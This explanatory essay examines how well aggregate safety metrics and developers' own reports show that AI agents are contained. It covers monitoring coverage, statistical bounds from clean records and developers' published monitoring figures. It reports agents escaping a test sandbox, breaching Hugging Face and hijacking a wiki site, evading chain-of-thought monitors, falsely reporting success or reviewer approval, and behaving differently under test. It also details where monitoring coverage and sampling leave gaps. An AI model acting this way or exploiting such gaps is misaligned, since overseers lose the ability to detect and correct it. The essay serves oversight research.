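# How reliable aggregate safety metrics and developers' own reports are as evidence that AI systems are contained

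## What a containment claim says and what evidence is offered for it

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system's actions within the computers, networks, permissions and tasks that its operator has authorised. It matters mostly for agents, AI models that use tools over many steps, for example to run commands or access a network. A chatbot that only returns text leaves little to contain, but an agent that writes and runs code can delete files, use a password it finds in a folder, or connect to a machine outside its task. Developers therefore run many agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to stop an agent from reaching anything outside it. They also keep a transcript of each run, which records what the agent did, including its tool calls and often its written reasoning, called the chain of thought.

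Outsiders rarely see any of this directly. They see reports that developers write about their own systems, and aggregate safety metrics, which are single numbers that summarise many runs, such as an average failure rate or a count of severe alerts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that researchers had warned that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat.

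### Three different claims

A developer that calls its agents contained may mean that an agent cannot get out, that it does not try to, or that somebody would catch it if it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards the same way. Security measures limit what a system can reach, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) makes unauthorised actions less likely, and monitoring detects them.

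The division has a longer history in work on safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
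- control: it could not do so given the control measures around it;
- trustworthiness: it behaves well despite being able to cause substantial harm;
- deference: credible AI advisers assert that it is safe.

The claim that a system "cannot get out" draws on inability and control, while the claim that it "does not try" is about trustworthiness. The claim that it "would be caught" belongs with control, provided that someone acts on the alarm in time. A containment claim also relies implicitly on deference whenever it counts one model's verdict on another as evidence.

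Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in a copy of its billing software, inside a sandbox meant to block internet access. It runs the agent a thousand times, and the network log shows no outside connections. The log would look the same if the block worked, if the block was badly configured but no run did anything to expose the flaw, or if the agent got out in a few runs by a route the log doesn't record.

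To show that the agent cannot get out, the company needs skilled attackers, human or AI, to attack that particular sandbox, and engineers to inspect its setup. To show that the agent does not try, it needs runs in which getting out would help the agent, such as one with a bug that the agent can fix only with a software package from the internet. Failed attempts count as much as successful ones here, so someone has to read what the agent did as well as check the outcome. "Trying" covers any action that tests the sandbox's limits, whether or not anything like an intention lies behind it. To show that the agent would be caught, the company needs examples of escapes, which it can plant among the transcripts to see how many its monitor flags. A monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspicious activity.

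The chance that a run ends in an unnoticed escape is the chance that the agent tries to escape, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the chance that the monitor misses a successful attempt. With invented figures of 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, that is 1 run in 50,000, or about 20 unnoticed escapes in a million runs. This calculation is right only if the monitor's miss rate was measured on attempts that escaped the sandbox, and a developer is more likely to have measured it on ordinary planted attacks. Successful attempts probably come from the most resourceful runs, which may also be the hardest to spot. If so, the true chance of an unnoticed escape is higher than the calculated one.

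The argument developers can rely on also changes as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability and control arguments both need the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Control arguments also depend on a red team, the people or models who deliberately search for failures as adversaries would, finding attacks at least as good as any the system could devise. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the system is comparable to human experts, and the paper concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue from trustworthiness instead. A good test record may not establish trustworthiness, because a model that recognises tests might produce the same record as a reliable one.

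According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls in deployment, when the model has wider access. A strong result for the training sandbox is therefore weak evidence about a model working on an employee's laptop. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) go further in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, arguing that safety is not a single quantity belonging to a model but depends on whether the whole surrounding system keeps errors visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. Their paper is a perspective piece with no measurements, but the billing example supports the narrower point that one number cannot stand for all three claims.

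### From an event to a published figure

The billing agent could fail by finding a forgotten credential and using it to enter a server outside its task. That event would have to go through a series of steps before it appeared in a public count.

Checking a containment claim requires a record of what the agent did. A transcript can leave out what a program did after the agent started it, and an agent with enough access might alter the record. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts, partly to prevent such changes, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

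The recorded run must then be monitored. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that is monitored. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its frontier models, which it considered the highest-risk work, and that it had not monitored every run that used tools. Because coverage measures activity rather than failures, 80% coverage may include far fewer than 80% of failures if they are concentrated in the unmonitored activity.

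Next the monitor must flag the run. Recall is the share of real failures that a monitor or test detects, so a monitor has no recall for transcripts it never receives. Monitors often work in layers. In the OpenAI system that NDTV Profit described in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers that need little compute first scan a model's internal activity, with a low threshold for flagging. A reviewing model then reads the recent conversation and tool use, and an investigating agent looks into whatever the reviewer flags. The later layers are there partly to discard false alarms, so they can also discard real failures. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. This is a sensible way to look for failures the classifiers missed, but it finds only those that the reviewer recognises.

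If the flag is not dismissed, a person judges how serious the event is. For the highest-priority alerts, OpenAI expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This rule at least guards against hasty dismissal. The handling of less urgent flags depends more on the judgement of whoever reads them.

The last steps are escalation and publication. Under the framework OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff assess it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. According to OpenAI's own account in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*,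 disclosure had previously been ad hoc, and staff often waited until they could collate several cases or add them to a new model's documentation.

Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

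The losses compound. The figures below are invented, and none of the individual rates looks disgraceful.

| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The failure happens | | 200 |
| A log records it | 90% | 180 |
| A monitor covers the run | 80% | 144 |
| The monitor flags it | 75% | 108 |
| The flag survives filtering | 50% | 54 |
| A person judges it serious | two in three | 36 |
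| Staff escalate it | five in six | 30 |
| The developer publishes it | 50% | 15 |

Fifteen failures reach the public out of 200. If the company halved its coverage the following year, it would publish seven or eight, and a reader comparing the two years would see an improvement, though the agents had failed exactly as often. The reverse happens when a developer buys a better monitor: its published count goes up and its agents are no worse. (A few of the losses may be proper ones. If the person who dismisses an event is right that it was trivial, a count of serious failures has lost nothing.)

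OpenAI cautioned that its incident reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Global News reported that the company also called the first six reports an initial set, not a full account of known cases. The six reports are therefore not evidence that failures are either rare or common.

### Ground truth and where to find it

Finding out how many failures the path has lost requires ground truth, meaning what the system actually did, as established by a record or test that does not depend on the measure being examined. A monitor's alerts cannot provide this because they leave out the failures it missed. Ground truth has four main sources.

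- **Records held by an affected third party.** The owner of a server that an agent entered has separate access logs, and OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them publicly, according to Global News.
- **Planted failures with known answers.** Testers feed a monitor synthetic attacks, which are constructed examples of harmful agent behaviour, or replay a recorded failure, as OpenAI did in the test that Business Today covered in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.
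- **Full searches of old transcripts.** Investigators go back through stored runs, including those that no monitor flagged, though the volume can force them to hand much of the reading to AI agents, as Axios reported of outside researchers who had six days for 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.
- **Outside tests.** A body that the developer does not control examines the system, on stated terms of access and with a stated right to publish.

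Each of these sources of evidence leaves gaps. A third party's logs show only the failures that reached that third party. Testers can plant only failures that they can think of or that have already happened. A search of transcripts misses anything the transcripts omit, and outside testers can examine only what they are given access to. Because the gaps differ, using two of these sources together gives much stronger evidence than using one of them twice.

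### The documents in which claims appear

Most public claims about containment come in documents that the developer writes. A system card accompanies a new model and gives test results and a description of the safeguards. In a risk report, the developer uses such results to judge how much danger remains. An incident report describes a single failure, the harm that followed and how the developer found out. Even a candid incident report doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

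Developers also publish more general documents about procedure. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. The report found that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit California's and the European Union's requirements. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI said that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Two developers' incident counts may therefore differ simply because they count different things.

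### Biased figures and imprecise ones

Imprecise figures scatter around the truth, so collecting more data of the same kind brings the estimate closer to it. This doesn't correct bias, which shifts the figures in a particular direction. If the company in the table published its count every year for a decade, the average would settle at about 7.5% of the real number. A margin of error calculated from those ten counts would be narrow, but it would not account for the undercount.

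Every loss between an event and its publication lowers the count, but test results can err in either direction. Developers rely on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make an estimate of misbehaviour too high or too low. In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will monitor or reward a task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a biased figure can be good enough for ranking models even if it gets the rate wrong.

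Pre-deployment tests can also err by missing failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the company's earlier tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen.

A figure can be optimistic, meaning that it makes containment look better than it is, even when the people reporting it disclose everything they know. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes results that a company trying to deceive its readers would have left out. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these results,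 but the disclosure does not correct the count of alerts, which falls when a model evades its monitor more often.

The wiki episode is harder to classify because people at the company knew about it and decided not to disclose it, for reasons the company later stated openly. The motive doesn't affect estimates of how often agents escape, since the count is one short either way, but it does affect the remedy. Better monitoring can correct an unintentional undercount, but outsiders will learn of an event the company chose to withhold only if someone outside the company has a record of it.

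## What averages and clean records can show statistically

### From a clean record to an upper bound

Suppose the company with the billing agent checks its thousand runs against an independent record and confirms that no run reached the internet. It still can't conclude that the escape rate is zero. If every run has the same chance p of ending in an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The company can rule out an escape rate of 1 in 100, which would produce a thousand clean runs about 4 times in 100,000, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce them 37% of the time.

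Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the failure rate p that would give a clean record over n runs only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A thousand clean runs give a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, or 1 run in 333. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record isn't evidence enough to show that it is.

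Test sets are small compared with deployments. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs will pass a thousand-run test 99% of the time, but over a million runs it will fail about ten times on average, and the chance that it never fails is roughly 1 in 22,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs. Other industries set targets that a clean record can't practically establish. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, establishing that would take three billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers in such fields also have to analyse how a system could fail, and the same paper notes that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors.

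Developers and researchers have published failure rates of zero for AI systems, and Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) collect some examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One study tested a version of OpenAI's o4-mini for misgrading and found none in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 930. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a share of 0.0% for attempts to circumvent automatic review. The upper bound for that result depends on the number of samples. A thousand would give a bound of 0.3%, and a hundred thousand would give 0.003%.

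Two clean records don't show which system is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing, then tested whether the training had made insecure code rarer. Two thousand samples from each version typically contained no failures, and it took a few hundred thousand to establish that the training had worked. Likewise, if a developer reports zero escapes for last year's agent and zero for this year's, those counts don't show whether the newer agent is less likely to escape.

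The rule of three also assumes that the tested runs resemble the runs that matter and that someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a reader how much more confident to be after a clean test. A likelihood ratio does, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for safety tests. The reader compares two hypotheses: that the model fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u, or at an acceptable one, p_s. The ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first rate divided by its chance under the second:

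[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, while a ratio of 0.1 divides the odds of the unacceptable rate by ten. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005, a clean run through AdvBench gives a ratio of 0.77. For a reader who thought the two rates equally likely, that lowers the probability of the unacceptable one from 50% to about 44%.

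A clean record on 520 prompts does little to distinguish a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts from one that fails half as often, or even from one that never fails. The first model gets through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and a model that never fails always does, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 0.59.

The situation is much better for common failures. The table shows Kaur's results for four suspected rates, each compared with half that rate.

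| Suspected failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come out clean | Likelihood ratio of that clean result | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

The last column is for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. At a suspected failure rate of 1 in 100, fewer than a thousand prompts are enough to meet that standard, and existing benchmarks can supply them. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against frequent failures.

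Kaur calls the most that a result can shift the odds its evidential ceiling. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. The number is ln 2 divided by half of 100,000. Below it, a developer would need more trials than it can run, or another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the sandbox. The 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and the boundary moves in proportion: a developer that can afford ten million trials can go a hundred times lower. (The same formula covers adaptive red teaming, where one campaign that reliably separates safe models from unsafe ones can outweigh thousands of fixed prompts.)

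In Kaur's comparison, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure when the suspected failure rate is 1%. Both results favour a lower failure rate, though the clean run does so more strongly, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts. For suspected rates below about 1.3 in 1,000, one observed failure provides more evidence than a clean run. Containment failures that a developer hopes are rare fall in that range.

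The paper is a preprint, and Kaur works for a security vendor, APIsec. Neither fact matters much for the derivation, which is a few lines of algebra that readers can check by hand. Kaur does not claim that it is mathematically new. The harm rates Kaur uses in the formula are less certain, because published estimates for leading models are sparse.

The formula also depends on where the trials come from. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test, a clean test puts no limit on its failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those were ordinary queries, though, and attack prompts should look different, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

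### What an average can hide

The discussion so far has treated every run as equally likely to fail. Real agents do many kinds of work, and some kinds give them far more opportunity to exceed their permissions. In a hypothetical example, a developer logs a million runs in a month. In 1,000 of them, the agent has network access and a task that it can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and it does so 5% of the time. It never fails in the other runs. The developer counts 50 failures in a million runs and publishes a failure rate of 0.005%, which is correct but is a thousandth of the rate in the 1,000 high-risk runs.

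A random sample makes matters worse. If an outside auditor draws 10,000 of those million runs, about ten will be risky ones, and there is a 60% chance that the auditor finds no failure at all. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.03% for the whole population, which is sound. For the risky group the auditor has ten clean runs, and ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. (For so few runs the 3/n shortcut is too rough, and the figure comes from solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 directly.)

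The pooled rate can also change when the agent has not. It halves if the developer doubles the number of harmless runs, and rises tenfold if customers start using the agent for ten times as much risky work. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the same structure among chatbot users, with a small adversarial group in a large and mostly harmless population. It proposes stating what fraction of users is adversarial and estimating the rate of violations given that fraction. The equivalent for agents is to publish the rate and the number of runs for each class of access.

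Even separate failure rates for each group can count minor and severe failures equally. For example, two agents might each break their limits 100 times in a million runs, giving both a failure rate of 0.01%. One might write a stray temporary file all 100 times, while the other does so 99 times and deletes a customer's database once.

Weighting failures by severity can still understate a severe one. Rabanser and colleagues score the harm of a violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and multiply the average score by the frequency of violations. On that scale, the agent that deleted the database scores only 3% worse than the other, because one severe failure counts as much as four trivial ones. Much steeper weights would separate the two agents, but someone has to choose them. Reporting a separate count for each class of severity avoids that choice and adds one line to a report.

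The rule of three also breaks down when runs share a cause of failure. Agents often work in copies of one sandbox, so a single mistake in its network settings exposes every copy. Survey statisticians account for this kind of dependence with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs in a group, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 when the runs are independent to 1 when the whole group passes or fails together. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide about as much information.

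If ten groups of 1,000 runs are all clean and the correlation within groups is 0.05 (these numbers are also invented), the design effect is 50.95, so the 10,000 runs count as about 196. Using 196 in the rule of three raises the upper bound from 0.03% to about 1.5%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from group to group. Here, such a beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 0.4%. The first bound is nearly four times the second, but even the second is thirteen times the naive figure. With a correlation of 1, the 10,000 runs would count as only ten, and the bound would be 26%.

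Developers seldom publish what a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate from the card how many of the 1,640 were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of failures and trials, and none with information about dependence.

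Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2.1% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. But Waymo's events varied from month to month about twice as much as independent events would. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

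Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so having a second such agent check the first adds less protection than multiplication suggests. Agents that exchange messages, as those in the attack on Hugging Face did, are even less independent.

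### Estimating rates too low to observe

When failures are too rare to count directly, a developer can try to infer their rate from near misses. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer on a later attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them over 10,000 random samples per request. The ranking of models also changed with more sampling. Llama-3.1-8B looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B or safer until the number of samples reached about a thousand.

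This means that each request has a hidden probability of producing the failure, and those probabilities carry information even when the test itself is clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, used them to forecast risks in deployments larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
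2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment. For 100,000 queries, that is the score which one query in 100,000 exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a flood too rare to appear in their records. For many distributions, the far tail has a simple shape regardless of the shape of the middle.

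Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared its forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

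The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of forecasts landed within one. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some forecasts are therefore much less accurate than most, and a developer can't tell beforehand which ones.

The same paper also tested the method on a task closer to containment. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a job) and measured how likely the same model was to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions under each prompt. Some of the actions involved moving the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. Forecasts of the misalignment probability under the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However,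 choosing an answer is very different from carrying out an escape, and the researchers caution that such answers may not match a model's behaviour on open-ended prompts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must stay straight out to the scale of deployment, and the test set must already contain the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

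In an example the researchers chose to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They had fitted the line to 250 prompts and applied it to 2,050 others from the same pool, so the method failed when extrapolating by less than one order of magnitude. This can happen when a kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the small sample but common enough to appear in the large one. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because they generated all the queries for a substance in the same way, which probably made the queries more uniform than real users' prompts.

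Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained against a score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the test, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. They checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their harmful requests, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude, though the meaning generally stayed the same.

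Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate for a given prompt without extrapolating across queries. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some of the probabilities in the paper are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

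Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare, using versions from before and after safety training. They reverse the change that the training made to the model's word probabilities, and continue past the earlier version until failures are frequent enough to count. From those failures they calculate how fast the rate falls as the training's effect is restored, and extrapolate to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement. For versions of Qwen3-8B, the method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from roughly a thousand labelled samples.

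Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate failure probabilities as low as one in a billion by adjusting the model's weights to make the failure more likely. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. They could verify this because they constructed events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

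These are the most promising ways past the limit set by the rule of three, and a developer could use them on its own models now. Outsiders mostly can't, because the methods need a model's parameters or its full word probabilities. The tests also involved single replies, short pieces of code and small models. An agent's escape may take hundreds of steps and depend on how a network happens to respond, and small errors in the weights multiply along a sequence of that length. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be unsafe even during an evaluation. A developer that makes an agent more likely to escape, in order to measure how often it escapes, needs to be sure the sandbox will contain it.

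### Measures in place of the mean

Even with better estimates of rare events, developers would still need to decide what they should report about ordinary performance. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering to replace the average success rate with twelve measures in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness compares its success under faults or rephrased instructions with its success in normal conditions. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety combines the frequency and severity of violations.

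Their measure of consistent outcomes shows what a mean leaves out. For each task it takes the success rate p over repeated runs and calculates (2p − 1)², then averages over tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed half the time. One always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the others, and scores 1. The other has an even chance at every task, and scores 0. An operator can work safely with the first agent by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, whereas no such rule would help with the second. (An agent that escaped on every run would also score 1, so the measure is no use on its own.)

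The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because violations are tail events that good marks elsewhere would hide. They instead treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over about two years of capability gains. Their work is limited as evidence about containment because it excludes deliberate attacks and relies on another language model to judge whether a violation took place. The safety measures are also frequencies over a finite set of tasks, so the rule of three applies to a perfect score as it does to any other clean record.

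Pan and colleagues argue that a safety metric is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the claim holds, and a record of exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. In their data on self-driving cars, companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. They would use incident reports that lack a record of exposure only to study causes.

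They also recommend all-of-k reporting, which gives the chance that an agent completes k runs without a failure. If an agent stays within its limits in 99.9% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 37% chance of doing so in all of 1,000 runs. The 37% figure is much closer to what an operator needs to know about containment, because one escape can be enough for containment to fail. Since runs often aren't independent, a developer should measure the all-of-k rate directly on batches of runs rather than calculate it from the average.

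The paper is a perspective piece and, apart from the driving data, mostly proposes methods without testing them on agents. But one of its simplest recommendations follows from the arithmetic of clean records. Evidence applies to a particular configuration, so a developer that changes the model, its tools or its permissions has to retest whatever the change could affect. If the billing company moves its agent to a new model after a thousand clean runs, the 0.3% bound applies only to the old model.

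## Monitoring figures developers publish about their own agents

The calculations for clean records assume that someone notices every failure. Inside AI companies, this depends mostly on offline monitoring, the review of transcripts after an agent has acted. When the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, reviewed the subject in 2026, it knew of only two companies that had published anything about how well their offline monitoring works, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*).

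### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI published its figures in March 2026, in an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models, reads each conversation in full, including the agent's chain of thought and tool calls. It gives anything suspicious a category and a severity level. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported the main results:

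- Less than 0.1% of the traffic lay outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups, so coverage was above 99.9%.
- Over five months the monitor had read tens of millions of runs.
- About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.
- No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (roughly, an agent secretly and consistently working towards a goal of its own).
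- The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and it found others that they had not reported.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so moderate alerts came from at most about one run in 20,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by other researchers, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% each. Each rate is at least about 400 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. Much of that gap may come from different definitions of severity. The study's severe cases include agents that falsely claimed a reviewer had approved their code, and OpenAI might have graded the same behaviour below moderate. The agents and their tasks probably differed too. Without a shared scale, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agents behaved much better or its monitor was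 much less likely to flag the same behaviour.

OpenAI's 99.9% figure from March is a share of standard internal coding deployments only. In its August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include training and evaluation runs, although it had also monitored some reinforcement learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on that evaluation.

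Which runs a developer counts can matter more than small differences in the coverage percentage it reports. Suppose a developer's staff start 30 million coding runs and its researchers start 10 million training and evaluation runs. If the monitor reads 99.9% of the coding runs and none of the research runs, it covers about 75% of all runs. If nine in ten escape attempts happen in the research runs, the monitor could see at most about 10% of the attempts. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect escape attempts to be concentrated in certain kinds of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations as unusually likely to produce unauthorised actions, because they reward persistence in working around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times.

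OpenAI has since extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. It claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the main weakness in July was coverage, and the extension addresses it. The claim is weaker evidence about how the monitor would handle the next incident, because OpenAI had already studied this one when it made the claim.

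### Anthropic's sampling rates and planted attacks

A security blogger's guide to Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the different rates at which the company monitors different kinds of internal traffic.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | The model's output | All |
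| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The coverage that a 0.2% sampling rate gives depends on whether the company samples whole runs or single calls to the model. If it samples whole runs, a run that goes wrong has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If it samples single calls, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one call from an agent that makes 1,000, but the calls it reads may be harmless.

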